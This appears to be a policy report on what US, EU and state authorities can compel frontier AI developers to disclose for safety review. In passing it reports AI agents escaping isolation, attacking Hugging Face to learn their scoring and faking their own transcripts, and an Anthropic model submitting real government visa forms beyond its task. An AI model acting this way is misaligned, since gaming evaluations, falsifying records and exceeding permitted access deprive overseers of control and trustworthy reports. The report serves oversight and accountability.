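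A simpler precaution, available now, is for the developer to give the reviewer a digital fingerprint of the filtered data, then keep the data and the checkpoints. The reviewer could then tell if anyone had altered the data afterwards, though the fingerprint wouldn't prove that Heron learned from nothing else. The developer has to provide the fingerprint before training starts, because one made after a regulator asks for the data proves very little.

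## Which internal documents matter, and does compelling them make staff write less down?

A digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered Heron's training data since the company made it, but to learn what the company's staff thought of the data, a reviewer has to read what they wrote to one another. Some internal documents can overturn a safety case without any new test of the model, as Boeing's internal record might have done for the 737 MAX.

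### Five kinds of document

| Document | What it could reveal about Heron | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable test results | A run in which Heron helped a novice, missing from the safety case | A fault in the test may have caused the result |
| Drafts of the risk assessment | A warning that someone softened or deleted | The author may have been correcting a mistake |
| Staff dissent | A specialist who thinks the tests were too easy, with reasons | The specialist may be wrong, or later tests may have answered the point |
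| Minutes of the release committee | What the people who approved the release knew at the time | Minutes often record the decision and leave out the argument |
| Incident logs | Occasions when a safeguard failed in use | A short log may mean few incidents or poor record-keeping |

Incident logs are especially useful for checking assumptions, such as the assumption in Heron's case that the filters are always on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's filtering, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. A reviewer who tested only the public product would probably have missed it.

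### What METR found in Anthropic's unpublished files

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, and raw samples from its tests of the models' behaviour. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

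Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model trained to avoid incriminating reasoning may simply stop writing it down.

METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model. It also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed to interview only one, whose account broadly matched the company's. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

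For a later model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR five passages redacted from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

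The most revealing record was a staff survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three called this likely and two thought it was already possible. After following up with those five, the company reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from private correspondence and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

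The survey had other faults. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so all sixteen could have chosen it while believing the probability was almost 50%. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and couldn't be certain whether they had put pressure on staff. It concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and months of public use without any sign of such abilities.

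Deeper access later led to a sharper disagreement with Anthropic. In autumn 2026, METR studied about 11 weeks of the company's internal data and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

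In these reviews, the documents mostly changed METR's confidence in the argument, not its overall conclusion. They might have changed more if the model had been closer to being dangerous. METR also depended on the company's consent. Even in October 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report, though it did not.

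### What the Hugging Face records settled

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

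The investigators had planned to stay two days. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The copy arrived late on the last day, and they felt unable to draw confident conclusions.

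OpenAI invited them back for two more days, and they tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

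For a third, two-day visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's name. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly selected messages to the exact actions that produced them, and believed that agents in the set had also produced six more. They discovered only with this fuller set that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. They estimated this affected about 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

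The records show that an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest. They also suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the tasks, and show that many recognised this was outside their assignment. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The agreed scope excluded other questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the break-in had gone and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder reported that shortly before METR agreed to these terms, it had called for independent investigations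 in which outsiders could run the models involved and analyse their training data.

The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A regulator that could demand the records would have less reason to worry about offending a company.

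### The chilling argument

The objection to compelled access is that staff will write fewer candid notes, or vaguer ones, if they expect a regulator to read them and use them against the company. They may raise their doubts by phone instead, or keep them to themselves, leaving less for the regulator to find.

Suppose Heron's engineers would record 100 serious doubts a year if no outsider could read them. A regulator without access sees none of these. If it gains access and the engineers then record only 60, the regulator sees 60, but the company's managers see 40 fewer, and one of those 40 might have led them to stop a dangerous release.

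A chilling effect doesn't by itself mean that the regulator learns less. The regulator does learn less if the company used to share the doubts voluntarily, or if staff stop recording nearly all of them. It can also learn less if the missing 40 are the most serious ones and it takes the remaining 60 as reassurance. The chilling-effect argument is strongest in this last case, because having many minor doubts on file makes the record look honest.

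The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), when a university wanted to withhold academics' confidential assessments of a colleague from a discrimination inquiry. The Court ruled against the university. It accepted that some assessors might become less candid, but thought that others might support their opinions with specific examples.

### Evidence from central banking, aviation and hospitals

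The most careful studies are of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its members knew that staff taped their meetings but thought the tapes were erased once the minutes were written. In late 1993 they learned that transcripts going back many years had survived, and the committee agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after the change. They found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the interest-rate proposals of the chairman, Alan Greenspan. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the economy or in the committee's membership.

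Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used a stronger design in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to measure the content of the debates and compared newer members with experienced ones, expecting newer members to react more strongly to publicity because they had more to prove. The newer members came better prepared and covered more topics, but took less part in open debate. A measure of each member's influence on what others discussed suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

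These studies support the idea that publicity makes people more cautious, but they concern statements that the public would eventually read under the speaker's name. A confidential file at a regulator is less exposed. But Heron's engineers could avoid creating a record at all, while the committee members could not prevent the recording.

In earlier work on the same committee, Meade found that between 1989 and 1997 members disagreed about 30% of the time in discussion but dissented in only about 7.5% of votes. A reviewer who saw only the votes of Heron's release committee might miss most of the disagreement.

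Aviation has a protected reporting system. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and others to report safety problems directly to it, but many distrusted an agency that could also punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes names before sharing the information, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reported them within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected around two million reports.

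That number shows that people will report their own mistakes when they trust the protection, but there was no comparison group, and filing a report also gives a pilot some protection against a penalty. Removing names hides who filed a report because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an incident may be enough to identify the company, and sometimes the engineer.

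American hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to specialist organisations, and the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally prevents plaintiffs from obtaining those analyses. Plaintiffs can still obtain the patient's medical record. In a 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. These were the hospitals' own opinions, so they don't show that the legal protection made staff more candid.

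An earlier study by the same inspector general suggests that fear may not be the main obstacle to reporting. It reviewed harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, before the rules implementing the Act took effect, and estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had missed 86% of harmful events. In most of these cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event. An AI company that wants a complete incident log should therefore start by defining which events count as incidents.

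### Do privileges make companies more honest?

From 1993, many American states passed laws that protected companies' environmental audits from disclosure, reduced penalties for violations that companies reported themselves, or both. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the laws had made factories audit or disclose more. The federal EPA opposed protecting audits from disclosure but offered to waive the punitive part of a fine if a company found, reported and corrected a violation promptly.

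*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations through the EPA's programme if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. The study was observational, and facilities that attract inspectors may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Still, it suggests that a promise of leniency works best when the company also expects a regulator to find the problem. The comparison with Heron is imperfect because environmental violations are defined in law, while an engineer's doubt about a biology test may not correspond to any violation.

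Bank supervision comes closest to the relationship an AI regulator might want. Examiners routinely read a bank's internal documents, and the bank examination privilege lets regulators keep their opinions and their exchanges with the bank out of lawsuits. The privilege does not cover purely factual material, and a court can override it for good reason. Judges justify it by saying that supervision depends on candour, but there is little direct evidence of how much candour it produces.

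Confidentiality also has the drawback that depositors cannot see what supervisors find, as became clear when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had the documents and had noticed many of the problems, but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

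### Who else can read the documents?

Heron's engineers may fear litigants or journalists more than they fear the regulator. A regulator can agree to keep a document secret and use it only for safety. A published document also reaches competitors and attackers. In a lawsuit, the other side can search for the most damaging sentence and show it to a jury.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators material that it won't publish. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but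 argued that publication could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was still able to tell readers that its conclusions rested on redacted material.

Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can already demand relevant emails, so an engineer at a company facing lawsuits has a reason to write carefully even if no regulator ever asks for anything. Giving a regulator confidential access may therefore do little more to discourage staff from writing things down. Documents protected by legal privilege are an exception, because most American courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows such a document to the government can no longer withhold it from opponents in lawsuits. Congress removed this problem for banks that share documents with their supervisors, and could do the same for AI developers.

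### Remedies and their costs

Confidentiality is the simplest remedy. It protects trade secrets and reduces embarrassment, but the public then has to trust the regulator. Publishing a summary of each review, with a note on whether important evidence is missing, would reduce the need for that trust.

The law could also limit how the regulator uses what it reads. It might bar fines based only on an engineer's candid note, as the FAA does for many pilots' reports. A company could then escape punishment by confessing to serious misconduct, so the protection should exclude deliberate concealment and false statements. It should also never stop the regulator from blocking a dangerous release.

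A privilege for self-criticism would go further and keep the company's analysis of its own failures out of lawsuits. People harmed by Heron might then lose the best evidence of what the company knew. Companies would also be tempted to label ordinary test results as self-criticism. A sensible boundary, as in the hospital law, would be to protect the analysis but leave the original facts available. But given the weak results from environmental audits, a legislature should hesitate before taking evidence away from victims.

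Regulators could also require companies to keep certain records. A company might have to log every dangerous-capability test before running it, record every incident that meets a set definition, and write down its reasons for each release along with any objections. Staff could still write bland entries, and the paperwork would take time. But a missing entry would be a violation, and the reviewer could compare the test log with records of computing use. METR has recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

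Employees will never write down some of their doubts. A whistleblower channel lets them take those doubts directly to the regulator, if the law protects them from retaliation. The channel depends on someone being willing to risk their career, and the regulator has to separate well-founded warnings from mistakes and grudges. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that staff have no concerns. When METR asked whether anyone had raised concerns about the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic said it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy, but an employee who distrusted the company's own channel would not have used it.

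Heron's reviewer can reduce this risk by routinely interviewing staff in private. The reviewer should choose whom to interview, because volunteers may be unusually content or unusually unhappy, and should ask everyone the same questions. If several engineers describe an argument about the biology tests that isn't in the file, the reviewer has found a gap in the record.

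## What can United States authorities force a developer to hand over?

No federal law about frontier AI lets American officials force Heron's developer to allow a reviewer to interview its engineers. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Officials who want more than a company offers have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as preparing industry for war or protecting consumers.

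United States authorities' powers to compel disclosure work fairly well for internal documents, but whether they extend to model weights is largely untested. Federal testers have examined unreleased models because the companies agreed to it.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a term that Congress has repeatedly broadened. Section 705, in Title VII, is the part that matters most to a reviewer. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, and it also allows inspections of a company's records, premises and property.

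*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Department of Commerce exercises this power and has mostly used it to survey defence-related industries. The department had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the power a new use. It told the department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very large general-purpose models. The companies had to report on three subjects:

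- how they trained the models and kept the training secure
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- how the models performed in red-teaming, meaning tests in which people try to make a model misbehave

Heron's developer would therefore have had to tell the government who held the weights, but would not have had to hand them over. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January that companies would begin filing reports. The department published few details of what it asked for.

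In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it each quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to do the same. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Act did not change, so a president could issue a similar order.

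Reports like these would have helped a reviewer of Heron somewhat. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so the company would have had a strong reason not to leave out a bad test result. But the reviewer would still have had to rely on the company's account of its own tests, with no right to repeat them.

The order's critics, who included Republican officials and some industry groups, argued that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds that argument legally dubious. It gives more weight to the complaint that the order stretched section 705, because earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, while the order required AI companies to keep reporting indefinitely.

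The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it only to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026), and Trump signed the extension on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Unless Congress renews the Act again, section 705, which contains the power to demand information, will lapse with it. However, section 705's own wording gives the president that power for two more years. A company that received a demand during those years could reasonably ask a court which wording prevails.

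### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which did not allow the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting power that Biden used.

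The government regularly uses Title I to get priority on orders for products a company already sells. For Heron, that would mean earlier service through the ordinary interface, which gives only black-box access. The president can also make a company accept a contract, or can allocate the company's "materials, services, and facilities". The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and its limits are unclear.

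The main legal question is whether the government can demand something that the company doesn't normally supply. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers two possible demands:

- **Claude without the contractual limits on its use.** The government could call this the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks that the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.
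- **Claude retrained without its safety restrictions.** This looks much more like a new product. It could also raise a free-speech problem, if choices about training are a form of expression.

The same question would arise if a reviewer wanted a helpful-only Heron. If the company had already made one for its own tests, the government could argue that the product existed, and the company would answer that it had never sold that version. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

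Hegseth wanted to remove restrictions on the military's use of Claude, not to check whether it was safe. His threat could still make inspections harder, because companies may now suspect that a government asking for an unprotected model intends to use it rather than inspect it.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. It can order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about partnerships between AI developers and cloud-computing companies. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions, asking how they tested for harm to children.

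The FTC can send a civil investigative demand only if it is investigating a possible violation. The demand can compel a company to produce existing documents, answer questions and give sworn testimony. In 2023 the *Washington Post* published one that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. In it, the FTC asked where the company's training data came from and how staff assessed risks before releasing a model.

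On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the confirmation reveals little about which records it has requested.

The FTC would have a good reason to examine Heron's file if the company had advertised that Heron could not help novices build weapons. A contrary test result in the file would be evidence of deception. If the company had made the claim only in a safety case for a government institute, the FTC would probably have to argue that releasing Heron was unfair to consumers, which is harder to show. If the company refused to hand over the file, the FTC would have to ask a federal court to enforce its demand.

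### Congress and criminal investigators

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony if the subject is within its remit and Congress could pass a law on it. The committee doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing. A company can't refuse just because a document contains trade secrets, and the committee may publish what it receives. The House committee's findings on the 737 MAX show how much such an inquiry can uncover.

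AI companies will probably receive more subpoenas from Congress in 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, among others. Senator Ed Markey joked about the large number of subpoenas to come.

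Congress may find it harder to enforce a subpoena than to issue one. Defying a committee's subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department, which answers to a Republican president, decides whether to prosecute. A chamber can instead ask a court to order compliance, but that takes time.

Prosecutors have stronger powers when they suspect a crime. A grand jury can subpoena records, and a judge who finds probable cause can authorise agents to search a building and seize what they find, in principle including weights. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil work on AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum, which focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The task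 force is therefore unlikely to review safety cases, but prosecutors could act if a developer lied in one, as they did when Cruise filed a false report.

The table sets out how far each power probably reaches.

| Power | What triggers it | Weights | Training data | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | A need for information to administer the Act | Inspection is arguable; Biden's order asked only who held them | Arguable | Yes, including test results |
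| Defense Production Act, Title I | A national defence need | Unclear; service through the ordinary interface is more likely | No | No |
| FTC study order | The FTC's decision to study an industry | No, only descriptions | Descriptions | Yes |
| FTC civil investigative demand | A possible unfair or deceptive practice | Untested | Untested beyond descriptions | Yes |
| Congressional subpoena | A subject on which Congress could legislate | Untested | Untested | Yes |
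| Criminal search warrant | Probable cause to suspect a crime | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Yes |

The table leaves out export controls because they mainly restrict who may receive a model, as the government's June 2026 directive against Anthropic did, and don't give safety reviewers access to it.

### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its annual budget is $15 million, according to Delo, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. The US centre's small budget lets it test only a few models thoroughly, however much access the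 companies give it.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of early government access to new models. It gives a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. If companies allow the full 30 days, testers will have about as long as the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate. But the order would also be consistent with companies allowing only a few days, which is what British testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

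The order also rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can release a model that worries the testers without breaking any licence condition. This prohibition doesn't bind Congress, and a later president could remove it.

In late September 2026, executives of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House covering internal controls and an outside auditor. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026). Delo points out that the accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but doesn't require them to notify regulators, and sets no deadlines for reporting. It also seems to leave most safety testing to the companies, without settling how the government would confirm the results.

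The accord might still have some indirect legal force. If a company publicly promised to appoint an auditor and didn't, the FTC could argue that the promise deceived customers. It has brought cases over broken privacy promises on this basis, but the argument would be weaker for a promise that few customers relied on.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Within days it had to deal with an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa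 applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

The Force responded that AI companies had to disclose such incidents and repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement.

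The demand has no clear legal basis. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. The White House task force, which Delo notes is not a regulator, likewise needs a statute to require reports from private companies. Section 705 is the most obvious candidate, but using it would take a formal order or regulation, probably from the Commerce Department.

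Clayton's remarks suggest that no binding duty existed yet. On 17 October, eight days after reports of the demand, he cited the visa episode as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. He also said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". An AI company that depends on federal contracts might well comply even without a binding duty.

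The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period would end on 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if counted from the Force's creation. At the meeting, the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to design a system for companies to warn the government of break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards).

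The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Their definition of a "control incident", as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, covers significant actions that an AI agent takes without instructions and that break the limits its operator set. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, but if Heron helped with a pathogen because someone instructed it to, that would not, because the action was not "uninstructed". A reporting system based on this definition would therefore miss the failure that matters most to Heron's safety case.

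Since then the Force has mostly made promises rather than rules. On 4 November, Michael said that within a week or two it would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply*. He warned that without a clear framework Congress might write a law "that could kill the industry". Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Force has also urged agencies to limit penalties for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells software tools and is not an established news source, so this needs confirmation. Such a policy would resemble the FAA's leniency towards pilots who report their own mistakes.

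### Limits on government demands

Even when a statute supports a demand, the Constitution limits what officials can ask for and what they can do with it.

**Demands for documents.** Courts give agencies a good deal of freedom to demand documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order for reports and accepted that an agency may investigate just to make sure a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority and reasonably specific, and the information must be relevant. A court would probably enforce an order for every test of Heron's biological abilities over the past year, but probably not one for all of the company's email. An agency that wanted the weights would have to explain why they were relevant to its inquiry, and the company would argue that supervised testing was enough.

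**Inspections.** In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Such a warrant is easier to get than a criminal one because inspectors don't need evidence of a violation if they can show that they chose the site under a neutral plan. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it refused to extend the exception to hotels. AI development has no long history of close regulation either, so an inspector who arrived unannounced at Heron's data centre would probably need a warrant or the company's consent.

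**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a law that let the EPA publish the company's safety data and use them when judging competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. Whether a taking had occurred depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because the new law stated how the EPA might use the data and Monsanto could choose whether to submit them in order to sell its pesticides.

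For Heron, the lesson is that Congress should state the rules before it collects anything. A regulator could owe a great deal of money if it promises to keep the company's documents secret and then publishes them, whereas reading them and keeping them secret preserves most of the secret's value. But stating the rules in advance is not a complete defence. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette, even though companies knew about the law when they sold their products there.

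**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer would have little basis for this objection to a demand for Heron's existing test logs, but could more easily challenge a duty to publish an opinion on whether Heron might cause a catastrophe. xAI has so far failed with a similar argument against California's training-data law.

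**Public records.** Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, so a developer may worry that competitors will request its file. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when the owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption lets an agency withhold records but does not require it to. A separate criminal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. These legal protections are reasonably strong, but they don't prevent leaks or theft.

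### What state officials can see

California has gone further than Congress with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including any role outside evaluators played in it.

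The state's Office of Emergency Services receives some material that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer has to send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. The summaries matter because companies can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports.

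Even so, officials see only summaries of the evidence. The law gives them no right to query a model, examine its weights or read its training data, and it doesn't require an outside audit. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so Anthropic's visa applications would not have qualified on that ground.

California's attorney general could learn more, because the office has general powers to subpoena documents when it investigates. It can also seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that removes trade secrets from something it publishes under SB 53 must keep the full version for five years, so investigators could request it. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, so an engineer might tell the attorney general about a missing test.

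New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The department already examines banks and insurers, so the new office could draw on colleagues who regularly review companies' confidential files, though few of them will know how to test a model.

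These laws may not bind developers for long. The Justice Department's new task force has absorbed a group that the attorney general set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. But Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress after the November elections, in which Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

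## What can the European Union and the United Kingdom demand?

The European Union's AI Act, unlike any law Congress has passed, lets officials demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, exercises this power through its AI Office. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) in WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter. The United Kingdom has no such law and relies on companies agreeing to give access.

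The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations normally counts as one, so Heron almost certainly would.

### From questions to fines

The Commission usually starts with Article 91, which lets it request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Heron's file would have to describe the training process, the data, and the methods and results of the company's tests. The Commission could also ask for the logs behind those results, but it doesn't get access to the model at this stage.

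In older areas of EU law, such as competition, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by binding decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. A decision obliges the company to answer, and the company can challenge it in court. Article 91 doesn't draw this distinction, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request as well as for answering it misleadingly. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company that ignored one could argue that the title made answering optional. The argument looks weak, and nobody has tested it, because every company replied.

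EU case law also lets a company refuse to give answers that would admit a violation, but the company must still hand over existing documents. A reviewer of Heron would therefore do better to demand the test logs than to ask whether the tests were inadequate.

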